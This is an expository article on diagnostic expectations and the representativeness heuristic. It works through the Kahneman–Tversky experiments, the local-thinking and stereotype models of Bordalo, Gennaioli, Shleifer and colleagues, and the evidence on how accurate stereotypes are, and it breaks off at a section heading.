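# Diagnostic expectations and representativeness as a model of belief overreaction

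## Forecasts, news and the representativeness heuristic

Diagnostic expectations are a model of how people forecast. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed it to explain why investors, managers and professional forecasters often become too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad. They took its central idea from the representativeness heuristic, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. According to the model, people give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely. For example, an analyst who learns that a company's sales have jumped should expect higher profits, but very good outcomes now come to mind so easily that the analyst neglects poor ones and raises the forecast more than the sales figures justify. Their 2017 paper, *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, uses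 the model to explain lending booms and the crashes that follow them.

Modern macroeconomics mostly assumes that people make the best possible use of the information they have. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) reviews tests of this assumption using surveys of households, professional forecasters, corporate managers and investors, and reports that their forecasts contradict it almost everywhere. Rejecting the assumption is easier than replacing it, because a replacement must predict the direction and size of people's errors.

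### Measuring an overreaction

The benchmark for any such statement is the rational forecast, which uses all available information correctly. It can still turn out wrong, since some of what determines the outcome has not happened yet. News is the change in the rational forecast between two dates, so a profit report that everyone could foresee contains no news. A forecast revision is the change in a person's stated forecast of the same outcome between two dates. The difference between a January forecast of this year's profit and a June forecast of next year's is therefore not a revision.

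Suppose that in January the rational forecast of a firm's profit for the year is $100 million, and three analysts all forecast that amount. Strong results in April raise the rational forecast to $110 million, so the news is +$10 million. From then on, the year's profit can only be $130 million or $90 million, with equal chances. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast.

| Analyst | April forecast | Revision | Error if profit is 130 | Error if profit is 90 | Average error |
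|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 110 | +10 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Overreacting | 120 | +20 | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Underreacting | 105 | +5 | +25 | −15 | +5 |

Overreaction is revising a forecast further than the news warrants, so that later errors run, on average, against the revision. The second analyst, for example, raises the forecast by $20 million, and profit then falls short of it by $10 million on average. Underreaction is revising less than the news warrants, so that later errors run, on average, in the same direction as the revision. The same patterns hold for bad news, with the signs reversed. A single outcome can't show whether an analyst overreacted, because an overreacting analyst can still turn out to be more accurate than the rational one, as happens here if profit comes in at $130 million.

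Why must the rational analyst's errors average zero after every kind of revision? Imagine that they averaged −3 whenever she had just revised upward by 10. She knows her own revision on the day she makes it, so she could subtract 3 from her forecast on those days and do better. Her original forecast therefore left some information unused, and was not rational after all. In symbols, let x be the outcome, and let F₁ and F₂ be the rational forecasts at an earlier and a later date. The error x − F₂ averages zero given everything known at the later date, and the revision F₂ − F₁ is one of the things known at that date. It follows that

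E[(x − F₂)(F₂ − F₁)] = 0,

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Past revisions do not predict a rational forecaster's errors, in either direction.

This gives researchers a test that does not require them to know the rational forecast. Bordalo and colleagues credit it to the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who used a forecaster's own revision as the measure of news and checked whether it predicted the later error. A negative relation in one person's forecasts indicates overreaction, and a positive one indicates underreaction. The test assumes that the forecaster knows how the quantity being forecast behaves. The errors of someone still learning how the economy works may look predictable only to a researcher with the full record.

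### Why economists wanted errors that respond to the world

An earlier theory of forecast errors, adaptive expectations, assumes that people forecast from past changes alone, using fixed weights. Suppose inflation has been 10% for years, and the central bank then credibly commits to 2% and delivers it. A forecaster who each year closes half the gap between the last expectation and the last outcome will expect 10% in the first year, then 6%, then 4%, then 3%. All of these forecasts are too high, and reading the bank's announcement would have prevented most of the error. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the general objection now known as the Lucas critique, that people change how they forecast when policy changes, so a rule with fixed weights fails just when policymakers need it. His paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* began with an example of the error that he thought had become a cornerstone of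 policy. Some economists had seen that prices and wages rise faster in booms and inferred that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom.

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, had already offered a remedy by proposing that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". This removed both the fixed weights and systematic error. Muth was less dogmatic than some who followed him. He worked out how prices would change if firms multiplied the weight on the latest shock by some factor above or below one, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether such biases mattered in practice. He also noticed that the bias has no effect on prices when shocks are independent across periods, because the latest shock then contains no information about later ones.

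Diagnostic expectations have a similar property. In the 2017 model, forecasts approach the rational forecast as persistence (how much of today's shock to a quantity carries over into later periods) falls to zero. More generally, the distortion exaggerates the true change in probabilities, so it varies with the process that generates the outcomes. A credible promise to end inflation would lower a diagnostic forecaster's expectation on the day of the announcement, perhaps to below 2%. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that their rule is immune to the Lucas critique. That seems a little strong, because a fixed number sets the strength of the overweighting, and the psychology doesn't guarantee that this number stays the same under every policy. Still, the rule avoids the specific failure of adaptive expectations.

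### Engineers, lawyers and prior odds

The psychological experiments compare people's answers with Bayes' rule, the formula for combining what was known before with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds, Q, are the odds before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio, R, is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The odds after the evidence are

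O = Q × R.

In a pile of 100 personality sketches, 30 describe engineers and 70 describe lawyers. The prior odds that a random sketch describes an engineer are 30/70, or 0.43. If the sketch drawn is of a kind four times as common among engineers as among lawyers, the odds become 30/70 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 63%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the same sketch would give odds of 9.33, or a probability of 90%.

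Kahneman and Tversky (1973) made this comparison in an experiment reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were 70 and 30. Both groups read the same five sketches, supposedly drawn at random, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio, R, for Jack's sketch, but the comparison doesn't require it. R is the same for both groups, so dividing the second group's odds by the first group's cancels it and should leave (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 for every sketch. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second group should have given him about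 84%.

The average answers were 50% and 55%. The gap was statistically significant, so the subjects did not disregard the composition of the pile entirely, but it was a small fraction of what Bayes' rule requires. Giving too little weight to how common something was before the new evidence arrived is called base-rate neglect. The subjects did understand the base rate, since they answered 30% and 70% when asked about a man they knew nothing about. Another description was of Dick, a married man of 30 without children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, yet the median answer was 50% in both groups, which means that even a useless description led the subjects to set the base rate aside.

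Kahneman and Tversky explained the result by representativeness. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and people using this one judge how probable an outcome is by how well it fits the evidence they have. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the collection that Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Tversky edited, connects this to base rates by noting that the number of farmers and librarians in the world has no effect on how closely a shy man resembles the stereotype of either. Someone who judges by resemblance will therefore ignore those numbers.

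The experiment can be interpreted in other ways. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, asked whether people neglect base rates in general or whether it depends on how they picture the problem. The composition of the pile is relevant only if the sketches were drawn from it at random, and the 1973 subjects had only the experimenters' word for that. A review, *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, treats base-rate neglect as conceptually distinct from the heuristic. This seems logically right, because the 50% and 55% show that people underused the base rate, but more evidence is needed to show that resemblance was the cause.

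In a study closer to ordinary forecasting, Kahneman and Tversky gave three groups the same ten percentile scores and asked them to predict each student's grade average. The first group was told that the scores were percentiles of the grade average itself, so it only had to convert them. The second was told that they came from a test of mental concentration on which the same person could score quite differently after a bad night's sleep. Good concentration does go with good grades, so this group was right to predict higher grades for higher scores, but a noisy measure calls for forecasts nearer to the average student. Its forecasts nevertheless rose by 0.029 grade points for each percentile point, against 0.030 in the first group. Only the third group, which was forecasting from a test of sense of humour, moderated its answers (0.022), and by less than Kahneman and Tversky thought it should.

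### Linda

The Linda problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) leaves much less room than base-rate problems do for argument about what subjects should have believed. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first, whatever one believes about Linda. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second.

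Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The word "probable" may also explain part of the effect, because it has everyday meanings that differ from its meaning in probability theory. The error rate fell to 56% when students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, although a bet may also help people notice that one option pays whenever the other does. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating-scale version. The error rate therefore depends a good deal on wording and training, and 85% is the top of the range.

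Tversky and Kahneman found that medical expertise did not prevent errors in judging probability. They gave internists short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms from most to least probable. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is very untypical of the condition, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, the doctors ranked the combination above the untypical symptom alone 91% of the time. Sixty of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. For a theory about professional forecasters, this result is perhaps more useful than results from non-experts.

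### Resemblance and diagnosticity

In this literature, "representative" has meant either similar to a typical member of a class or diagnostic of the class. Tversky and Kahneman used the first sense when they asked students how closely Linda resembled the typical feminist and the typical bank teller. In the second sense, a trait is representative of a class if it is much more frequent there than in some relevant reference class, even if it is rare in both. Of 105 students, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, yet 83% of a different group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced that often. Multiple divorce is representative because people believe it is much more common among actresses than among other women.

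An attribute can be representative in one of these senses but not the other. Most students in the same study thought it more representative of a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135, while most of another group recognised that more women were in the heavier category. A weight near the middle of the range is typical of Stanford women but would hardly help anyone distinguish them from women elsewhere.

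The economic models formalise diagnosticity. In *What Comes to Mind*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010) assumed that people first recall the scenarios that best distinguish a hypothesis from its alternatives. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to beliefs about groups and used a ratio of two frequencies as the measure. This ratio appeals to economists because anyone with the data can compute it, whereas measuring resemblance requires asking people. But Bordalo and colleagues note that the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths had already used such a ratio to explain which examples people call representative, without assuming that it distorts beliefs about how common things are. The claim that representativeness distorts those beliefs therefore needs separate evidence.

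The choice also leaves part of the original findings unexplained. Dick's sketch fits engineers and lawyers equally well, so it is diagnostic of neither. A rule that only overweights whatever the evidence has made more likely would leave the answers at the base rates of 30% and 70%, but the subjects said 50%. Resemblance can explain that answer, since Dick seems as much like an engineer as a lawyer.

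The representativeness heuristic works better when the evidence is informative. Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the heuristic with a medical test. Doctors tend to overestimate the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease, because sick people are more common among those who test positive than among those who test negative, even when they are rare in both groups. In the forecasting model, a future state of the economy replaces the disease, and the latest news replaces the test.

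## Representativeness as a ratio, and the kernel of truth in stereotypes

In 2010, Gennaioli and Shleifer turned diagnosticity into a model of belief, which they call local thinking. The model includes a measure of how representative each possibility is and a rule for how much people overweight the representative ones. A local thinker has all the relevant facts in memory but recalls only some of them when answering a question, then reasons correctly from those.

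### Local thinking

Gennaioli and Shleifer's opening example is a voter judging a candidate. While courting Jewish voters in New York in 1972, George McGovern stopped at a hot dog stand in Queens and asked for a kosher hot dog and a glass of milk. Kosher rules forbid combining meat and milk. How much should this blunder lower a Jewish voter's opinion of his fitness for office? Gennaioli and Shleifer invented the following shares for candidates who make such a blunder.

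| | Familiar with Jewish concerns | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 2.4% | 43% |
| Unqualified | 2.6% | 52% |

The correct probability that a candidate who commits the blunder is qualified is 45.4%, the sum of 2.4% who are qualified and familiar with the rules and 43% who are qualified and unfamiliar. The blunder is almost irrelevant because hardly any candidate, qualified or not, knows the rules. In the simplest version of the model, a local thinker recalls only the scenario that best predicts each hypothesis. Familiar candidates are slightly more often qualified (48%) than unfamiliar ones (45%), so "qualified" brings to mind a familiar candidate and "unqualified" an unfamiliar one. The voter therefore compares the 2.4% who are qualified and familiar with the 52% who are unqualified and unfamiliar, and gets 2.4 ÷ 54.4 = 4.4%, about a tenth of the right answer. The error is so large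 because few qualified candidates are familiar with the rules. In a companion example with a more informative blunder, most qualified candidates are familiar with Jewish concerns, and the local thinker's answer is 15.8% when the correct one is 17.5%.

The same mechanism can reproduce the Linda problem. Suppose that of every 100 women who fit Linda's description, 80 are feminists and 20 are not, and that three of the feminists and one of the others are bank tellers. Tellers are relatively more common among the non-feminists (5% against 3.75%), so "bank teller" brings to mind a teller who is not a feminist. The local thinker counts only that one woman as a "bank teller" but counts three as a "feminist bank teller", and so judges the second more probable, even though all four are bank tellers. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that someone who recalls one scenario for each category can make this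 error only if the scenario recalled for the broader category is not its most likely one.

In the 2010 paper, the representativeness of a scenario is the probability of the hypothesis given that scenario, such as the 48% above. Later papers use a ratio and credit it to the same source. Let Pr(t | G) be the share of a group G that has trait t, and let −G be the comparison group. The representativeness of t for G is then

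R(t) = Pr(t | G) ÷ Pr(t | −G).

A trait with a higher ratio R(t) is also a better predictor of membership in G. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with trait t belongs to G rather than −G are the prior odds times R(t), and the prior odds are the same for every trait.

Frydman and Frydman, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, object to using one formula in every setting. They argue that Kahneman and Tversky explained their results with assumptions specific to each experiment and never offered a general rule. Their account of the history seems right. It means that the psychologists' experiments can't simply be taken as evidence for the formula, but it doesn't count against the formula as a hypothesis.

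### The stereotype formula

The 2010 model concerns how likely a hypothesis is. The 2016 paper *Stereotypes* asks what people expect a member of a known group to be like. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people have the true shares in memory but retrieve a distorted version. In the form that later became standard,

believed share of t = Pr(t | G) × R(t)^θ ÷ Z.

Theta (θ) sets the strength of the distortion. Z is the sum of Pr(t | G) × R(t)^θ over all the traits, and dividing by it makes the believed shares add up to 100%. If θ is zero, or if every trait is equally common in both groups, the beliefs are correct. The distortion can inflate the believed share of a rare trait, but a trait that nobody in the group has stays at zero whatever θ is.

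The ratio has the same form as the likelihood ratio in the problem of the engineers and lawyers, where subjects needed it to infer a man's group from his traits. Here the group is already known, so the correct probability of trait t is Pr(t | G), and multiplying it by the ratio is an error.

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the idea with Irish hair colour. Their figures for red hair are accurate, and those for light and dark hair are approximate.

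| | Red | Light | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (true share) | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| World | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Ratio | 10 | 2.86 | 0.59 |
| Believed share in Ireland, θ = 0.5 | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Believed share in Ireland, θ = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Believed share in Ireland, θ = 2 | 74% | 24% | 1% |

With θ = 1, multiplying each true share by its ratio gives 0.10 × 10 = 1.00 for red hair, 0.40 × 2.86 = 1.14 for light and 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.29 for dark. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.44, gives believed shares of 41%, 47% and 12%. The believer therefore overestimates the share of redheads by a factor of about four and puts the dark-haired share at about a quarter of its true value.

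Bordalo and colleagues write that someone thinking of the Irish discounts both blond and dark hair. At θ = 1, however, the formula raises the believed share of light hair from 40% to 47%. The formula inflates a trait's share when its ratio, raised to the power θ, exceeds Z, and at θ = 1 the ratio for light hair does (2.86 against 2.44). Once θ is above about 1.35 it no longer does, because the believed share of red hair grows enough to reduce the shares of all other hair colors. At θ = 2, the believer therefore underestimates how common light hair is among the Irish, even though it is nearly three times as common in Ireland as in the world.

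### Similar groups and the choice of weighting rule

The stereotype of Florida is that its residents are old. A draft of *Stereotypes* by Bordalo and colleagues gives the ages from the 2010 census.

| Age | 0–19 | 20–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 24.0% | 31.7% | 27.0% | 17.4% |
| United States | 26.9% | 33.6% | 26.4% | 13.1% |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.33 |

Florida and the rest of the country have nearly the same age distribution, and in both the largest bracket is 20 to 44. The oldest bracket is the smallest, but it distinguishes Florida from the rest of the country, which the 20 to 44 bracket doesn't. Someone who guesses that a Floridian is elderly will be wrong about 83% of the time.

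Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups rank the traits in the same order from common to rare, the most representative trait is not the most common one for at least one group. If the groups rank the traits in opposite orders, the most representative trait is also the most common for both. The stereotype of the blond Swede is fairly accurate for this reason, since most Swedes are blond and most other Europeans are not. A single comparison can also produce one accurate stereotype and one inaccurate one. In a 2012 Gallup poll cited by Bordalo and colleagues, 58% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats held creationist views, while 5% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats believed that humans evolved without God's involvement. Most Republicans therefore fit the stereotype that they are creationists. The stereotype that Democrats believe in evolution without God is based on their most distinctive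 view, but about four in five Democrats don't hold it.

These results concern which trait comes to mind first. The error in the whole belief depends on the weighting rule, and *Stereotypes* allows several. The most extreme is truncation, where people recall only the few most representative traits and give the rest a probability of zero, as in the 2010 model. A milder rule multiplies the weight by a constant fraction for each step down the ranking. Under the ratio rule, with its exponent θ, the weights depend on how much the traits differ in representativeness as well as on their order. These rules give the following believed shares for both examples.

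| Rule | Red-haired Irish (true share 10%) | Floridians aged 65 and over (true share 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule, θ = 1 | 41% | 23% |
| Weight halves with each rank | 24% | 42% |
| Only the top two traits recalled | 20% | 39% |
| Only the top trait recalled | 100% | 100% |

*Stereotypes* states in its abstract that beliefs are distorted "particularly when groups are similar". From the table, this seems to hold for the rules based on rank but not for the ratio rule. Ranks depend on the order of the ratios and not on their size, so the elderly top the Florida list with a ratio of 1.33 just as redheads top the Irish list with a ratio of 10. Under the ratio rule, beliefs become accurate as the groups converge, because every ratio approaches one.

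Truncation also depends on how finely someone divides the traits, since splitting "65 and over" into two brackets changes what the top bracket contains. It produces underreaction as well as overreaction. Gennaioli and Shleifer show that informative evidence leaves a local thinker's answer unchanged if the same scenarios still come to mind. Bordalo and colleagues find something similar for two groups whose performance follows bell curves of equal width. The weaker group can improve for years with little effect on its stereotype, but a small further gain that takes it past the other group then reverses the stereotype, a jump that does not occur under the ratio rule.

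Common traits may also be easier to recall because they are common. In an extension, Bordalo and colleagues rank traits by Pr(t | G) ÷ (Pr(t | −G) + k), where a larger k gives more weight to how common the trait is in the group. They say the basic logic still holds, and for most purposes it does, but their best-known example holds only when k is small. With the hair figures above, light hair replaces red as the first trait that comes to mind about the Irish once k exceeds about 0.03.

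### Exaggerated averages and exaggerated spread

When traits lie on a numerical scale, such as age or income, the model also predicts errors in believed averages. Suppose that the ratio R(t) rises all the way along the scale, so that each higher value is more representative of G than the one below it. Bordalo and colleagues prove that people then overestimate the average of G and underestimate that of the comparison group, under any of the weighting rules that changes beliefs. The weights for G rise along the scale, so applying them moves probability from low values to high ones, which raises the average. For the comparison group the ratios are inverted, so probability moves toward low values and the average falls.

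Florida meets the condition, since its ratios rise with age from 0.89 to 1.33. If the average ages within the four brackets are 10, 32, 55 and 75, the true average age is 40.4 in Florida and 37.8 in the United States. With θ = 1, someone comparing the two would believe the averages are 43.3 and 35.5, a gap of 7.8 years instead of 2.6.

For groups that are not too different, the ratio rule has a simple approximation:

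believed average of G ≈ true average of G + θ × (true average of G − true average of −G).

The same distortion applies to the other group in the opposite direction, so the believed gap is about 1 + 2θ times the true one. With θ = 1 it is three times as large, as in the Florida figures.

Bordalo and colleagues apply this to beliefs about gender and mathematics. On the 2013 American college admission test, men averaged 531 points out of 800 in mathematics and women 499, and men were twice as likely to get a perfect score, but the distributions overlap almost entirely. In the model, people think of top scores as typical of men, so they overestimate the difference between ordinary men and women. With θ = 1, they would perceive the 32-point gap as nearly 100 points. As Bordalo and colleagues point out, test scores also reflect effort and other people's investment, and the model does not address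 innate ability.

When two groups have the same average but differ in spread, a stereotype can exaggerate the spread of the more varied group. This result requires both distributions to be symmetric around that average and to cover the same range, and the ratio to be lowest in the middle and rise towards both ends. Suppose that in one group 25% of people have low skills, 50% medium and 25% high, against 15%, 70% and 15% in the comparison group. With θ = 1, the believed shares for the first group are 35%, 30% and 35%. The average is still correct, but the group seems more polarised than it is. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that Americans may see immigrants this way, as either unskilled or very skilled. Theories of stereotypes more commonly hold that a stereotype makes the members of a group seem more alike.

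### When the kernel of truth fails

Social psychologists used the phrase "kernel of truth" long before economists did. In the model, it refers to a distorted belief that gets the direction of a real difference right but exaggerates its size. Bordalo and colleagues note that their model yields such beliefs in some cases "but not always", and exceptions are easy to construct.

Suppose that in a new industry 10% of firms make no profit, 45% make $1 million and 45% make $2 million. In an established industry the shares are 1%, 69% and 30%. The new industry is slightly more profitable on average, at $1.35 million a firm against $1.29 million. But making no profit is ten times as common there, so it is the new industry's most representative outcome. With θ = 1, someone comparing the two industries would believe that 51% of the new firms make no profit, and that the average profit is $0.83 million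 in the new industry against $1.16 million in the established one. These beliefs exaggerate a real difference in how often firms make no profit, but they reverse the ranking by average profit. This can happen because the ratio of the new industry's share to the established industry's falls and then rises as profit increases, which violates the condition for exaggerated averages.

The data in a person's memory may also be wrong. The model assumes that people remember the true distribution, so the kernel of truth partly follows from that assumption. Bordalo and colleagues mention that news media report the same episodes of terrorism many times, and that someone who counts each report as a new case will recall such episodes too easily. The formula would then exaggerate a difference in news coverage. Similarly, the stereotype of someone raised on propaganda may magnify a difference that never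 existed.

### Rival accounts of stereotypes

In the economic theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, an employer who can't observe an applicant's ability relies on the average ability of the applicant's group. The employer is right about that average, though the practice may be unjust and can become self-fulfilling if people who expect such treatment stop investing in skills. In the 2016 model by Bordalo and colleagues, beliefs about a group's average are usually wrong and depend on which other group the employer compares it with. Statistical discrimination predicts that changing the comparison group won't change beliefs about the first group, and Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment with coloured T-shirts.

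Another tradition treats stereotypes as false and derogatory generalisations that come from prejudice or serve the interests of dominant groups. Bordalo and colleagues accept that this may explain important cases, including stereotypes rooted in slavery and continuing discrimination. They object that many stereotypes are flattering or fairly accurate, and that stereotypes change. Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first. This change shows that stereotypes respond to facts, but motives may still play a part. The model takes as given which groups people compare and which traits they talk about. A prejudiced person could choose both selectively, and representativeness would then produce the stereotype.

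Confusing Pr(t | G) with Pr(G | t), the share of those with the trait who belong to the group, would lead people to underestimate the share of redheads among the Irish, whereas the stereotype overestimates it. If one person in a thousand worldwide were Irish, about 1% of the world's redheads would be Irish. Someone who confused the two shares would therefore guess that 1% of the Irish have red hair, when the truth is 10%.

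The model also differs from a simple failure to use base rates. Consider a disease that affects 5% of people, and a test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. After a positive result, the correct probability of disease is 49%. Someone who ignores the base rate will say 95%, and the ratio rule with θ = 1, taking people who test negative as the comparison group, gives 99%. These two answers are hard to tell apart, but the predictions differ more clearly after a negative result. Someone who ignores the base rate then gives the patient a 90% chance of being healthy, down from 95% before the test, even though the test found no disease. This can't happen in the 2016 model, because beliefs always move in the direction of the evidence. Bordalo and colleagues find their version more natural, but wrote that they knew of no experiment that tested this difference.

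### The evidence on accuracy

Surveys find exaggerated beliefs about groups only in some domains, although the model, if it describes how people generally think about groups, predicts exaggeration wherever its conditions hold. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". They also cite work by the psychologist Lee Jussim and others in which many studies of race and gender find roughly accurate beliefs, while other studies find that people overestimate or underestimate the true differences. For race, researchers have reported roughly accurate beliefs about academic ability, income and births outside marriage, and exaggerated beliefs about personal attributes. One study found accurate beliefs about poverty rates, and another found exaggerated ones. The evidence for exaggeration is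 stronger for age and for political groups.

A newer study of gender stereotypes by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, reported in PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, found a similar pattern. People were better at judging which sex scores higher on a trait than at judging by how much, and they both exaggerated and minimised the differences. Correct judgements of direction fit the kernel-of-truth view, but minimisation contradicts its claim that stereotypes exaggerate real differences.

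How much this matters for the model depends on θ. Since the believed gap between similar groups is about 1 + 2θ times the true one, people who judge a gap to within a fifth of its real size can't have a θ much above 0.1. Beliefs that understate a gap would need a negative θ, which the model rules out. Badly informed people may give cautious answers near the middle of the scale, which would shrink the gaps they report and could hide an underlying exaggeration. But unless someone measured this caution separately, a model that included it could fit almost any result. θ may also vary by domain, in which case we could learn little about one domain from an estimate in another. In slides from 2020, Bordalo and colleagues describe the kernel of truth as confirmed in data on political, gender and ethnic groups. This is a fair description for political groups, but for gender and ethnicity it goes further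 than their own 2016 review of the literature.

Psychologists also disagree about how accurate stereotypes are. In Nautilus' *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, Jussim criticises a review by Naomi Ellemers, who had written that widely shared stereotypes suggest a kernel of truth. Readers can take "kernel of truth" to mean that stereotypes are largely right or that they are mostly wrong. The economists' definition is narrower than either reading and can be checked against data.

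A stereotype has a kernel of truth when it exaggerates a real difference in the data. The exaggerated belief is still false, and the data neither explain the difference nor justify it. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a cross-national study, coauthored by Eagly, which found that the stereotype of women as the kinder and more caring sex is stronger in countries where women are more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. People in those countries are generalising from a real pattern in who does which work, but that pattern may itself be the product of earlier stereotypes and barriers. Even a perfectly accurate belief about a group is a poor guide to any one member when the groups overlap as much as they usually do. In the case of ethnic stereotypes about crime, Bordalo and colleagues note that the most common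 kind of person in every group is honest and peaceful.

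## Whether memory produces the distortion

The stereotype formula describes an error without explaining why people make it. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues trace the error to how people search their memories. People estimate how common something is by recalling examples, and some examples are easier to recall than others.

### From a cue to a frequency

Suppose someone wonders what colour hair Irish people have. The word "Irish" is a cue that prompts memories, and the memories most similar to it come first. In the model, the similarity of red hair to "Irish" rises with the number of red-haired Irish people someone has come across, and falls with the number of redheads from elsewhere. Dark-haired Irish people are more numerous, but memories of dark-haired Spaniards and Italians may make them harder to recall, which psychologists call interference. Dark-haired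 people are then underrepresented among the Irish people who come to mind. The person treats this group as a fair sample and overestimates how many of the Irish have red hair.

Let a be the share of all remembered people who belong to the group and have the trait, and b the share who have the trait but belong to other groups. The weight of a trait in recall is

(c + a)^α ÷ (c + b)^γ,

and dividing by the sum of the weights gives the believed share. Here α sets how closely recall follows frequency, γ sets the strength of interference from other groups, and c is a small constant that gives every trait some chance of coming to mind. If c is zero and α equals 1 + γ, this becomes the ratio rule, with θ equal to γ. The formula behind diagnostic expectations is therefore one special case of the memory model. Whether people's memories fit that case is a separate question.

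### The T-shirt experiment

In the 2016 experiment with coloured T-shirts, Bordalo and colleagues showed participants 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds, long enough to notice a difference between the groups but too short to memorise them. After a few unrelated questions, participants estimated how many children in each group wore each colour, with a reward for accuracy. In both conditions, the girls wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the control condition, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. In the other condition, the boys wore 12 blue shirts instead of the green ones, so only girls wore green. The experimenters also varied which colours they used for which shirts, in case one colour was more memorable.

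The girls' shirts were the same in both conditions, so the boys' shirts should not have affected beliefs about the girls. Among the 301 participants, 35% of those in the control condition named the girls' less frequent colour as the most common, compared with 46% of those who saw that colour only on girls. The girls had one more shirt of the more common colour. On average, participants in the control condition thought they had seen 0.54 more shirts of that colour, while those in the other condition thought they had seen 0.72 fewer.

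That is a swing of 1.26 shirts. If participants knew that each group had 25 children, the believed share of the rarer colour rose by only about 2.5 percentage points. The two colours were almost tied, so this small shift changed many people's answer about which was more common.

The T-shirt version was the last and most refined of several. Across all six samples with designs of this kind (741 participants), participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer with the less frequent type when it was representative, and five of the six samples showed an effect in the predicted direction. Bordalo and colleagues also ran experiments in which the types had a natural order and participants judged which group had the higher average. The pooled effect was again 9.3 points, but only three of five samples showed an effect in the predicted direction, and the result just missed the usual threshold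 for statistical significance (p = 0.062). The effect seems real, but it does not appear in every sample.

### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

The same paper examines political beliefs that people formed outside the laboratory. One dataset covers 45 moral questions, on which 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives either gave their own position or guessed the position of a typical liberal or conservative. The other comes from the American National Election Survey, whose respondents placed themselves and the two main parties on ten political issues in various years. Together they give 111 comparisons between a believed difference and a true one.

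People exaggerated the difference between liberals and conservatives in 109 of the 111 cases. Both liberals and conservatives did this, and the average exaggeration was 0.62 positions on scales of six or seven points. The error tended to be larger when a group's most representative, or distinctive, answers were not its most common ones. On whether it can never be right to kill a human being, conservatives' most common answer was also their most representative, and people misjudged the conservative average by only 0.09 positions. On whether caring for someone weak or vulnerable is morally relevant, conservatives' most representative answers were uncommon, and the error was 1.06 positions.

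Bordalo and colleagues also found in simulations that a model in which people forget a group's least representative positions matched the data better than one in which they forget its least common positions. The first model fit the data best when people kept four or five positions in mind, which implies a fairly mild distortion.

The regressions support the model less fully than the count of 109 suggests. As predicted, the more liberal the liberals were on an issue, the more conservative people thought the conservatives were. But the ratio rule also implies that when the true conservative average rises by one position, the believed average should rise by more than one. Given the estimated influence of the liberal average, it should have risen by 1.58, but across both datasets it rose by 0.96. Beliefs about particular issues therefore followed the facts less closely than the rule requires,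 and some respondents may have assumed that conservatives are conservative about everything.

Another weakness of the election survey is that it asked where the parties stood, but the paper compares the answers with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. If a party is more extreme than the people who lean toward it, which can happen, some of the apparent exaggeration would be accurate. The moral questions avoid this problem and show a similar error (0.66 positions, against 0.59 in the election survey). Neither dataset can separate the effect of memory from that of news coverage, which may emphasize political differences.

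### Orange numbers and blue words

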